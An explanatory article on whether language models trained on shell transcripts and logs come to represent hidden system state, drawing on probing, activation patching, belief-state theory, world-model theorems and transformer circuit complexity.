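# Do language models build internal representations of system state from shell and log text?

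## What shell and log text shows, and what it leaves out

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and runs them on a computer. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text from what came before, are now commonly trained on shell text, including both the commands and their printed output. Much of what happens on the machine never appears in that text. Files can move or disappear without any printed trace, and a program's log can repeat the same line while the state of the system changes. Does a model that learns to predict such text come to represent the unseen state internally? There are several kinds of evidence on this question, and they are easy to confuse.

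### Nine commands

Below is a short session in bash, the usual Linux shell. The last column gives the true contents of the machine after each line and is not part of the text.

| Line | Command | Printed output | True state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mkdir site` | | `site/` exists, empty |
| 2 | `cd site` | | same files; the shell now works inside `site/` |
| 3 | `echo "port=443" > new.conf` | | `new.conf` (port=443) |
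| 4 | `echo "port=80" > app.conf` | | `new.conf` (port=443), `app.conf` (port=80) |
| 5 | `echo "call Ana" > notes.txt` | | `new.conf` (port=443), `app.conf` (port=80), `notes.txt` |
| 6 | `mv new.conf app.conf` | | `app.conf` (port=443), `notes.txt` |
| 7 | `rm notes.txt` | | `app.conf` (port=443) |
| 8 | `ls` | app.conf **(list ends)** | unchanged |
| 9 | `cat app.conf` | port=**443** | unchanged |

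The first two commands make a directory and enter it. `echo` with `>` writes a line to a file, and `mv` renames a file, replacing any existing file with the new name. `rm` deletes a file, `ls` lists the files, and `cat` prints a file's contents. Bold type marks the output that only a reader who has kept track of the files could predict with confidence.

Less of this output than one might think requires tracking the system's state. `ls` sorts names alphabetically, so a reader who knew only the three file names would also put `app.conf` first. The test comes just after, when the list ends instead of continuing to `new.conf`. In line 9, `port=` is easy to predict because both configuration files began that way, but the number is harder. Repeating the most recent port in the text gives 80, and so does repeating the number beside the name `app.conf`, but the correct answer is 443. To get it, the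 reader has to follow line 6 back to line 3.

The *system state* is the set of facts about a machine that determine what later commands do and print: files and their contents, the working directory, permissions, locks, variables, and running processes. The *transcript* is the text of commands and their printed output, in order, which here means the two middle columns. A *silent command* changes the state and prints nothing about the result, as lines 1 to 7 do. An *outdated value* is the last value written in the transcript for a fact that has since changed. From line 6 onwards, 80 is the outdated value for the port in `app.conf`.

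Unix programs are meant to print nothing when they have nothing surprising to report. *Basics of the Unix Philosophy*, a list of design rules, calls this the Rule of Silence. An account on the website Linuxtopia traces the rule to the slow printing terminals of 1969, on which every unnecessary line wasted the user's time. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, now includes this silence in its specifications for some commands. The *mv(1p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual lists standard output as "Not used", and The Open Group's page for `rm` has the same entry. Both commands write to the screen only to ask for confirmation or report a problem.

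Because commands print errors when they fail, a lack of output is also informative. `mkdir site` would have printed an error if `site` had already existed, so a careful reader knows after line 1 that the directory is new and therefore empty. But identical transcripts can leave the system in different states. Two names on a Unix system can point to the same file, and if a user moves one onto the other, the POSIX Programmer's Manual allows `mv` either to leave both names in place or to remove the first, without printing a message in either case.

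A larger gap is the state of the machine before the session starts. A real machine may hold years of files, installed programs and settings, and the transcript contains only the parts that some command prints. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TerminalWorld*, which turns public terminal recordings into test tasks. They collected 80,870 recordings from asciinema, a website where people share their sessions, and kept 9,492 after filtering. For each of these, an AI agent tried to build a machine on which a cleaned-up version of the recorded commands would run, and it succeeded for 5,035. Some of the failures had other causes, such as resources that were no longer reachable, so the figure is only a rough measure of what the recordings lacked. But the agent could correct its guesses by running the commands and reading the errors, which is impossible for a model that only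 reads the transcript.

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) calls terminal output "a lossy textual projection of the container state", where a container is an isolated environment in which the commands run. It argues that predicting the output therefore requires tracking the state, but this argument has gaps, which the next section examines. The text omits some of what was on the machine before the transcript began, and a reader can only guess at that. It also omits later changes that produced no output, but a reader can often work these out by replaying the commands. Experimenters testing whether a model tracks state will usually stick to changes that can be worked out this way, since otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the text didn't contain enough information.

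### Logs

A log is the similar record of events that a program writes as it runs. It often lacks the commands altogether, so the reader has to infer the state from the events and from knowledge of the rules that connect them. Take a login log:

```
09:14:02  authentication failure  user=ana
09:14:09  authentication failure  user=ana
09:14:15  authentication failure  user=ana
09:14:31  authentication failure  user=ana
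09:25:40  session opened          user=ana
```

The first four lines differ only in their times. If the machine locks an account on the third failure in a row, the failure count is one after the first line and two after the second, and the third failure locks Ana out. The error message stays the same. At 09:14:31 she types the right password, but the login still fails. By 09:25:40 the lock has expired, and no line records when.

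This is close to how Linux machines behave. The Linux-PAM Manual's *pam_faillock(8)* page describes a module that counts each user's failed logins and locks the account after too many. A successful login clears the count, unless the account is already locked, in which case even the right password produces an error. By default, according to the manual's *faillock.conf* page, only failures within a 15-minute window count, and the lock ends after ten minutes. The example assumes that an administrator has used the module's options to hide its messages from the user and keep them out of the system log.

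Even the lockout threshold is unclear from the manual. According to the settings page, the account locks when the number of failures *exceeds* the limit, which is three by default. In the worked example on the other page, a limit of four locks the account after four failures. With a limit of three, Ana would be locked out at her fourth failure under the first wording and at her third under the second. A reader with both the log and the manual could therefore still misplace the lockout by one line. An experiment described later uses login records like these.

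### How a model takes in a transcript

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of one. *Next-token training* adjusts the model so that it gives higher probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. The measure of success is *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

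Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A lower value means better prediction. Suppose 443 is a single token. A model that has followed the move might give it probability 0.98, which adds 0.02 to the sum (with natural logarithms). A model that copies the number beside the file name might give it probability 0.02, which adds 3.91. Over a transcript of a hundred tokens, this changes the average by about 0.04. A model can therefore have a good overall score and still get the state wrong, because few tokens depend on it.

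Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes at each token and layer are its *activations*. A mechanism called *attention* lets the computation at one token use earlier tokens directly, however far back. In the models behind today's chat systems, the computation cannot use later tokens. The *residual stream* is the running vector at each token, which every layer reads and adds its result to.

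The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model from the lab Reflection with 52 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token. Five out of six attention layers in Beam reach back only 512 tokens, so only the remaining ones have direct access to all earlier tokens.

A person at a terminal has to remember what happened earlier, but a transformer can use attention to look back at the text. It therefore doesn't need to keep an up-to-date inventory of the files. It can wait until line 9 to work out the relevant part of the file tree, using lines 6 and 3. If the model contains a *state representation*, meaning a pattern in the activations that varies with the system state and that the model's later computation uses, the pattern might cover a single file and exist only at the point where the text requires it.

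Much of the shell text in training data comes from public code and forum posts. For example, the pretraining corpus of *daVinci-LLM* (2026) includes GitHub repositories and posts from 364 Stack Exchange communities. A forum post usually quotes the failing command and its error, but seldom the work before it. Full sessions are rarer. The training mix in *OctoLong* (2026) lists two million Stack Exchange threads and 6,987 terminal trajectories, which record an AI agent's commands and their output. There are also recordings of human sessions. *Neural Computers* (2026) used about 1,100 hours of them from asciinema, though to train a video model.

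The supply of agent trajectories is growing because developers can generate them. For *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) had agents work through generated tasks in containers, then fine-tuned models on the results. In *Terminal-World* (2026), which is separate from the benchmark with nearly the same name, the average trajectory has about 13 steps and 18,000 tokens, leaving far more room for silent changes than nine lines do. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning on agent sessions applies the loss only to the agent's own tokens, so the terminal's replies serve as context but not as prediction targets.

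### Three claims

Suppose a model has read the session as far as `cat app.conf` and is about to predict the output. Saying that the model "knows" the port is 443 could mean three things.

The claim that a model tracks system state could mean three things. The state may be *decodable*, so that someone with access to the activations can tell that `app.conf` now contains 443. The model's outputs may be *consistent* with the state, so that 443 gets a higher probability than 80, or an agent running on the model opens the right port. Or the model may *use* an internal representation of the state to produce its output, so that changing the representation would change the prediction to match.

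A model's prediction can match the system state without depending on the text that set it. Port 443 is common in configuration files, so a model might favour it here for that reason alone, without using line 6. Experimenters guard against this by varying the numbers and the order of the commands. The activations can also contain the right value while the prediction comes from somewhere else. Most disputes about whether models "have" a picture of the machine rest on evidence for one claim, such as that the activations contain a value, and a conclusion about another, such as that the prediction depends on it.

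### Reading activations, and changing them

The usual way to test whether a fact can be decoded from a model's activations is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the fact from them. The fact might be whether a file is locked. The experimenter generates many transcripts, using a simulator to supply the true state for each, then runs the model on them without changing its weights and saves the activations at a chosen token and layer. After training the probe on this data, the experimenter tests it on transcripts not used in training.

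A probe's score means little on its own, because the model's activations are computed from the text and some of what the text implies may be readable from surface cues. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore treats baselines that reconstruct the fact from the input as part of what it means to find a representation. One such baseline is the *text-only baseline*, a classifier given only the words of the transcript. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) probed Qwen3-8B for which files were locked in a small simulated file system. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but a classifier that saw only weighted word counts reached 0.77.

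A second check is the *untrained-model control*, which applies the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still hold a scrambled copy of the input, and a probe can extract a good deal from that. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had two trained models read instructions for pouring and draining coloured liquids, then probed for the final contents of each beaker. The probes were right for about 75% of beakers, compared with 64.9% when the weights were random. A rule that always gave a beaker's initial contents, even where they had changed, scored 62.7%. The gain from training was therefore real, but only about 10 percentage points.

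A probe can also memorise its training labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, which assign each word a random label and train the probe on those labels. They subtract the probe's score on the control task from its score on the real one. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a later comparison in which a probe scored 97.5% on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on random labels. The difference was clear only when the researchers measured how many bits it took to describe the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 thousand for the real labels and 470 thousand for the random ones.

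A probe that passes all of these checks still does not show that the model uses the state. The probe may have picked up a property that merely correlates with the state, or, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the later layers may never use what the probe found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into component features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own output flipped the output substantially more often than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe. In a related study in 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased a decodable property from the activations and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

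To show use, then, one has to intervene. In *activation patching* the experimenter replaces some activations in one run with those from another run and measures how the output changes. For the session above, one would prepare a second copy that differs only in line 3, where `new.conf` gets port 8080 in place of 443. The model reads both copies, and the experimenter saves the activations. Then the model reads the first copy again, but at one layer and a few chosen tokens the experimenter overwrites the residual stream with the vectors from the second. Mouseli and Moayedi score the result by the recovered fraction, which in this example would be

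$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{443}}{x_{8080} - x_{443}}$$

where $x$ is some output of interest, for instance the log-probability of 8080 after `port=`. If the patch does nothing, $R$ is 0. If it moves the output all the way to that of the second copy, $R$ is 1.

The meaning of a patching result depends on which tokens are patched. Overwriting the port number in line 3 before the first layer is the same as editing the text, so the output changes as expected. Patching is more informative at tokens that are identical in both copies, such as the file names in line 6. If a patch there makes the model predict 8080, the activations at the `mv` command must carry the port number forward, and later computation must use it.

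A high $R$ shows only that the output depends on the patched activations, which may hold an outdated value. When Mouseli and Moayedi patched cases in which the model was acting on an outdated lock value, they still recovered over 80% of the difference in the action.

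## When predicting the next token requires knowing the state

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether a model trained on next-token prediction could ever do more than copy the people who wrote its training text. Sutskever thought it could. He said that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it. He was talking about people, whose thoughts and feelings produce the text, so a good enough predictor would have to work out those thoughts and feelings.

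Shrivastava and colleagues apply the remark to terminals, arguing that a model has to track which files earlier commands created and which tests they broke to predict what the terminal prints. They also build a training method on this idea, which a later section covers. The terminal version is easier to check because an experimenter can inspect the files on a machine but not the feelings of a stranger on a forum.

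Something close to Sutskever's claim is a theorem if "well" means "perfectly", but if it means "about as well as trained models do", the claim is empirical and has known counterexamples.

### What perfect prediction demands

Let $h$ be a history, meaning all the text so far. The process that produces the text gives each possible next token $x$ a probability $P(x \mid h)$, and the model gives it $q(x \mid h)$. The model's expected cross-entropy at this point splits into two parts:

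$$-\sum_x P(x\mid h)\,\log q(x\mid h) \;=\; H\big(P(\cdot\mid h)\big) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, the uncertainty that no predictor could remove given only this history. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $P$. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if it matches the true distribution after every history that can occur.

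If two copies of the nine-command session differ only in line 3, where one has port 443 and the other has 8080, the true next-token distributions after `port=` in line 9 differ. A perfect model's outputs must then differ too. The output is a fixed function of the final activations at that token, so those activations must also differ.

That argument is valid, and it is the core of the case for "forces". But it shows only that a perfect model must distinguish histories that call for different predictions, not that it must merge histories that call for the same one. A model could meet this requirement by keeping every character of the transcript, with nothing inside it resembling a file, provided it could still compute the right answer at line 9.

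### Histories that amount to the same thing

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, shows how much of the history a perfect predictor needs when the system is deterministic. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, and each token either leads from the current state to exactly one next state or is illegal there. Two histories belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both, and each group is one state of the smallest automaton that accepts exactly the legal sequences. For any two different states of this automaton, some continuation, possibly a long one, is legal after one and illegal after the other.

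Computational mechanics provides a probabilistic version of this rule for random processes. As *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) restates it, two pasts are equivalent if and only if they give the same prediction of the future. A group of equivalent pasts is called a *causal state*. Shalizi and Crutchfield showed in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that the causal states are the minimal representation consistent with accurate prediction. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping of pasts that predicts the future equally well is a refinement of the causal states, meaning that it can split them but can't merge them, except for pasts with probability zero.

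In a shell, `mkdir a` followed by `mkdir b` leaves the same directories as the two commands in the other order. `mv a b` leaves the same files as `cp a b` followed by `rm a`, timestamps aside. But an interactive bash session also keeps a list of the commands typed, which `history` prints, so the same later command can give different output after almost any two different sessions. People seldom type `history`, so a model can predict almost as well if it treats the two sequences in each example as equivalent.

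### Files the transcript has never shown

Often the history doesn't settle the state at all, because the machine held files before the session began. A reader can then only keep track of the odds. The *belief state* is the probability distribution over possible system states, given what the transcript has shown so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating it when a new token $x$ arrives:

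$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, one for each possible state. $T^{(x)}$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a system in state $i$ emits the token $x$ and moves to state $j$. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user enters a project directory that the transcript has never listed, and a reader gives even odds that it contains a `Makefile`, the file that the command `make` needs. Users type `make` next with probability 0.4 if the file is there and 0.05 if it isn't. If the user types `make`, the probability that the file exists rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89. The command is evidence even before it prints anything, because people usually know what is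 in their own directories. If `make` then prints an error that it found no makefile, the probability falls to zero.

Some researchers use "belief state" more broadly, to mean any summary of the history that is enough to sample the whole future correctly. A distribution over hidden states is one such summary, because two histories with the same distribution also have the same probabilities for every possible future.

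### What never reaches the text

All of these definitions refer only to future text, so they leave out much of the machine's state. In the nine-command session, `notes.txt` contained the words "call Ana" until line 7 deleted the file. After that, a perfect predictor has to keep the fact that the file is gone, because `ls` will show it, but it can drop the words. It can also drop the contents of a file that still exists but that nobody will ever read.

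In practice, the chance that a file will be read later is rarely zero, but remembering the file helps less as that chance falls. So when a probe fails to find some fact about the machine, the reason may be that tracking that fact never helped the model predict its training text. A pre-registered experiment on web logs, described later, tests a prediction based on this argument.

### Carrying the state or working it out again

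After `mv new.conf app.conf`, the next thing in the transcript is the shell's prompt, which the model can predict without knowing that the port is 443. The port doesn't matter until three commands later, so does the model have to keep track of it in the meantime?

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size memory, so it cannot recover information from an earlier line once it has dropped it. Shai and colleagues cite a proof that a recurrent network that predicts the next token as well as possible must hold in its memory everything about the past that bears on the entire future. They call this implication "much less obvious" for transformers.

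It is less obvious because a transformer can wait until line 9 calls for the port, then look back and work it out, within the limits of what one pass can compute. The next section covers those limits. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove formally that, for some sequences, a model can be an exact next-token predictor even though the vector that goes into its output step is not a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude more generally that transformers have no built-in pressure to compress the history into a compact state. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) makes the same point.

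The transformer architecture makes this result less surprising. Attention at later tokens uses what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, while the last layer's output is used only to predict the next token. If a transformer carries the state forward at all, the state should therefore be found in lower layers.

Researchers who want the state in that last vector have had to add a term to the training loss. Hu and colleagues add a second network that reads the text backwards from the end, and train the model to predict both the token after a prefix and the token before a suffix. Teoh and colleagues train a small extra network to predict the model's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the vector must be a belief state, meaning that one can generate the rest of the text by repeatedly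 sampling a token from the vector and updating it, without going back to the history.

So next-token training doesn't require a transformer to keep a running state, but small transformers often do. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on text from *hidden Markov models*, simple random machines that move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of them, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens. Its belief states are points in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the trained model's final residual stream reproduced this fractal. The match improved during training, and it held when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the mapped points collapsed to a single point at the centre of the triangle.

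The second machine can test whether a model represents distinctions it doesn't need for predicting the next token. Mess3 can't, because its belief states mostly differ in their next-token predictions too. The second machine emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. A reader who joins midway has to work out where in the cycle the text is, which gives 36 belief states, many of them with identical predictions for the next bit. The model represented these belief states across all its layers together, but not in the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between belief states in the combined activations matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect fit), against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions, so the model represented distinctions that didn't affect its prediction of the next bit.

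Of the three claims, this is evidence for the claim that the state is decodable. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the model uses these patterns to update its beliefs. Their machines had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they note that for natural language the belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model of real terminals could hold at most a compressed version of the belief state.

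*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) offers an explanation for why a transformer would keep more information than it needs to predict the next token. The training text consists of random walks on a square grid, each of which must end at a set point after 20 steps. The current position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the rest of the walk, but predicting only the next step requires less information. In one version, obstacles give three squares the same next-step probabilities but different probabilities for the steps after that. Transformers with one or two layers reached the best possible loss, and their activations just after the first attention step still differed between the three squares.

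The models needed almost no extra computation to get this information. The first attention step averages all the moves so far, weighting them about equally, and the model represents left and right as opposite directions in a plane, and likewise up and down. The average is therefore the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. The paper attributes the extra detail to the ease of this computation, not to its being needed to reduce the loss.

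It's doubtful how far that carries over to shells, because displacement is a sum and doesn't depend on the order of the moves, while the result of file commands can depend on their order. If files `a` and `b` both exist, `mv a b` followed by `mv b c` leaves one file, and the same commands in the other order leave two. Averaging over the commands gives the same result for both orders.

### Nothing fixes the form

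Even if a model carries the state, the loss doesn't determine how the activations encode it, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs. Most probes are linear, so they look for a fact along a direction in the activations. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer, with weights set by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves the two-bits-and-comparison task perfectly but doesn't represent its belief states linearly. They therefore treat the linear geometry in trained transformers as a finding about training that the theory did not guarantee.

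The grid walks give a milder example. Sixty recurrent networks reached the same loss as the transformers, and a linear probe could read the position from them too. But the position was mixed with other variation in the recurrent networks, while in the transformers it accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations after the first attention step. Two models can predict equally well and have quite different internal representations. If a linear probe finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the information is absent.

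### What a mistake costs

The gap that matters most for real models is that training stops short of the optimum. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one token in 500 depends on a silent `mv`, and that a model which ignores the move loses one bit there, meaning that it gives the right token half the probability it should. The average gain from tracking is

$$\frac{1}{500}\times 1\ \text{bit} = 0.002\ \text{bits per token}$$

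If the model's loss on such text is one bit per token, perfect tracking lowers it to 0.998. If transcripts make up one per cent of the training data, the gain over the whole mixture is 0.00002 bits per token. Learning many other regularities, such as the wording of common error messages, reduces the loss more.

Even this small gain adds up to two million bits over a billion tokens of transcripts, and a large model trained for long enough learns many rare things. Neither this arithmetic nor the average loss can show whether a given model has learned to track state, so a fair test scores the state-dependent tokens separately.

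There are obstacles besides the size of the reward. Hu and colleagues study a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one starting point. The text lists all the connections, names the start and the goal, and then gives the path between them. After the first step, every point has only one way onward, so only the first step is hard to predict. With five paths, guessing that step gives a loss of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, which is large for one token.

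Models trained with standard next-token prediction did no better than guessing. They quickly learned to follow any connection from the current point, and the share of correct paths never exceeded one divided by the number of paths. Transformers can represent the right solution, but Hu and colleagues prove that once a model has perfected this shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), which is notoriously difficult for gradient-based training. Their own model, trained with an extra loss, solved every version they tried.

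Copying the number beside a file name is a similar shortcut for shell text. It is right most of the time, and a model can learn it early. The puzzle shows that training can fail to ever find a solution that predicts much better, but not that the copying shortcut causes the same failure.

### Legal turns in an impossible city

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a model whose predictions fall slightly short of the optimum can still be very wrong about the world. They first prove that, when the world is a finite automaton, a model has recovered the whole automaton if the next tokens it allows after every history are exactly the legal ones.

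The paper then gives an example in which a model can be almost always right without tracking the state. Two players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A column is a legal move unless it is full, so a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of board positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. For a terminal, compression would mean treating `mv a b` the same as `cp a b` followed by `rm a`, and distinction would mean using the 8080 on line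 3 to tell histories apart.

They applied the tests to models trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with perturbed distances, and one from random walks. The last column gives the share of valid routes when they replaced the model's choice at 10% of turns with another legal turn picked at random.

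| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location readable by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Perturbed shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read the taxi's location from its activations nine times out of ten. But after a few forced turns, the model could almost never reach the destination. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes that the random-walk model produced, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes corrupted at the random-walk model's error rate. That map was far closer to Manhattan, so the model's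 mistakes were not just random errors added to an accurate map.

The low distinction scores need careful interpretation, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the goal, and the distinction test counts that as a failure to recognise them. The compression test also treats a turn as allowed once its probability passes 0.01, so a difference too small to affect the loss much can count as an error. But the collapse under detours doesn't depend on either choice, and it happened even though the current location could be decoded from the model with 91% accuracy. The model therefore had a decodable location without a consistent representation of state.

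The training data made a large difference. The random-walk model had seen taxis in many places that a sensible route would avoid, and it still completed 74% of its routes when three-quarters of the turns were forced. Training data also mattered for models of the board game Othello. One trained on random legal games scored well on both tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on tournament games did neither. If the pattern holds for terminals, tidy sessions by experts may teach a model less about the machine than agents' failed and wandering attempts.

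### Agents with goals

Another argument for necessity is based on action instead of prediction. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which here means the transition probabilities of its environment (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$).

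The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a software test passes 35% of the time, and the agent must run it 20 times. Offer it a choice at the start: one first action commits it to getting more than $k$ passes, another to getting $k$ or fewer. A competent agent takes the likelier side, so it bets on "more" while $k$ is 6 or below and on "fewer" from 7 upwards. The point where it switches, 7 out of 20, gives away the 35%. For goals of up to $n$ steps and a failure rate $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent, the error is at most

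$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.105, and it gets tighter with longer goals and better agents. But Richens and colleagues also prove that if agents optimize only for the immediate result of their next action, their choices need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

The theorem's assumptions leave out most of what makes terminals hard. The environment must be finite, its rules must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other, which no machine with a running clock satisfies exactly. More importantly, the agent must see the full state at every step, so the theorem covers knowing what `rm` does but not remembering that someone ran it. It also doesn't apply to a model that only predicts transcripts, because such a model pursues no goals.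 Richens and colleagues add that the proof establishes that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent sees the full state, and allows agents that act at random. The theorem still holds for failure rates below one half, even if every state looks identical to the agent. In the proof, the best strategy after the first choice is to move at random, so the agent needs the probability of each transition but never has to know which state it is in.

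The result also requires goals that refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the true state if its goals refer only to what it can observe. Terminal tasks can have either kind of goal. Shrivastava and colleagues score their agents by running tests on the machine at the end of each task, so success depends on the files themselves. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent rewarded only for what appears on the screen.

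## What a transformer can work out in one pass over a command history

When the next token in a transcript depends on the current state, the model gets it right only if its layers can compute that state from the text. A transformer goes through its layers once for each token it predicts. Whether one pass is enough depends on what the commands did. Some histories need only a single lookup, while others need a long chain of steps, each using the result of the one before.

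### Three operations worked by hand

A user writes 80 to a file called `port`, overwrites it with 8080 and then 443, and types `cat port`. To predict the output, a model only has to find the last write to `port` and copy its value. Attention suits this kind of *overwriting*. If each write to `port` gets a score that rises with its position in the text, the last write has the highest score and attention can fetch its value. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that one layer is enough for an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the highest score. Real attention spreads some weight over every token and works with a fixed number of bits, so in a long enough text it can no longer distinguish two neighbouring writes. This may not matter much at practical lengths. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained on up to 256 assignments,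 with a common method of encoding positions, handled roughly ten times as many.

*Toggling* is different. Suppose a script called `flip` creates a file named `lock` if there isn't one, deletes it if there is, and prints nothing. If the file is absent at the start, it exists after any odd number of runs, such as seven, and is absent after any even number. The order of the runs doesn't matter, but the reader has to account for every one, because missing a single run reverses the answer. Deciding whether a count is odd or even is called the *parity* problem.

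*Swapping* two file names takes three commands:

```
mv a t
mv b a
mv t b
```

If `a` holds 1 and `b` holds 2, swapping their contents through `t` moves the 1 to `t`, the 2 to `a`, and then the 1 to `b`. If a third file `c` holds 3, swapping `a` with `b` and then `b` with `c` leaves 2, 3, 1 in `a`, `b` and `c`. The same swaps in the other order leave 3, 1, 2. The reader therefore needs every swap, in order, to work out what each file holds. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items, and applying several in sequence is called composing them.

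One could answer `cat a` by working backwards. The last command to write to `a` was `mv b a`, so the next step is to find what `b` held just before that, which depends on the previous write to `b`, and so on. Each lookup is as easy as the one for `port`, but each one after the first has to wait for the previous result. A transformer that does one lookup per layer will run out of layers if the chain of swaps is long enough.

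### Circuits of fixed depth

Computer scientists compare such problems by asking how deep a circuit must be to solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input, but only polynomially, and a gate can take any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits have threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1.
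- *NC1* contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 contains more, but the 2026 papers still state this as an assumption.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes attention layers as parallel stages of computation, whose number stays the same however long the text is. Within a stage, attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. Threshold gates can do this addition in a fixed depth if the number of bits in each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, so a fixed stack of layers is still a circuit of fixed depth. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers without writing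 out reasoning first.

Composing permutations of five items is probably outside TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is *complete* for NC1, which means that it belongs to NC1 and that a very simple translation turns any other NC1 problem into it. His proof builds an AND gate out of rearrangements. Suppose a session has four steps: $p$, $q$, undo $p$, undo $q$. The steps involving $p$ run only if a condition $x$ holds, and those involving $q$ only if $y$ holds. If either condition fails, the steps cancel and every item ends where it began. If both hold, and the order of $p$ and $q$ matters, the items end up rearranged. With five items, one can choose $p$ and $q$ so that the resulting rearrangement can serve as the $p$ of another gate, which allows gates to be nested to any depth. With four or fewer, nested gates always return the items to their original order after a few levels.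 Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length.

If a fixed transformer could follow swaps among five files in sessions of any length, it could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. If they differ, every transformer has some length beyond which it must get some sequences of swaps wrong. The theorem doesn't establish that length, and it can be greater for a deeper model.

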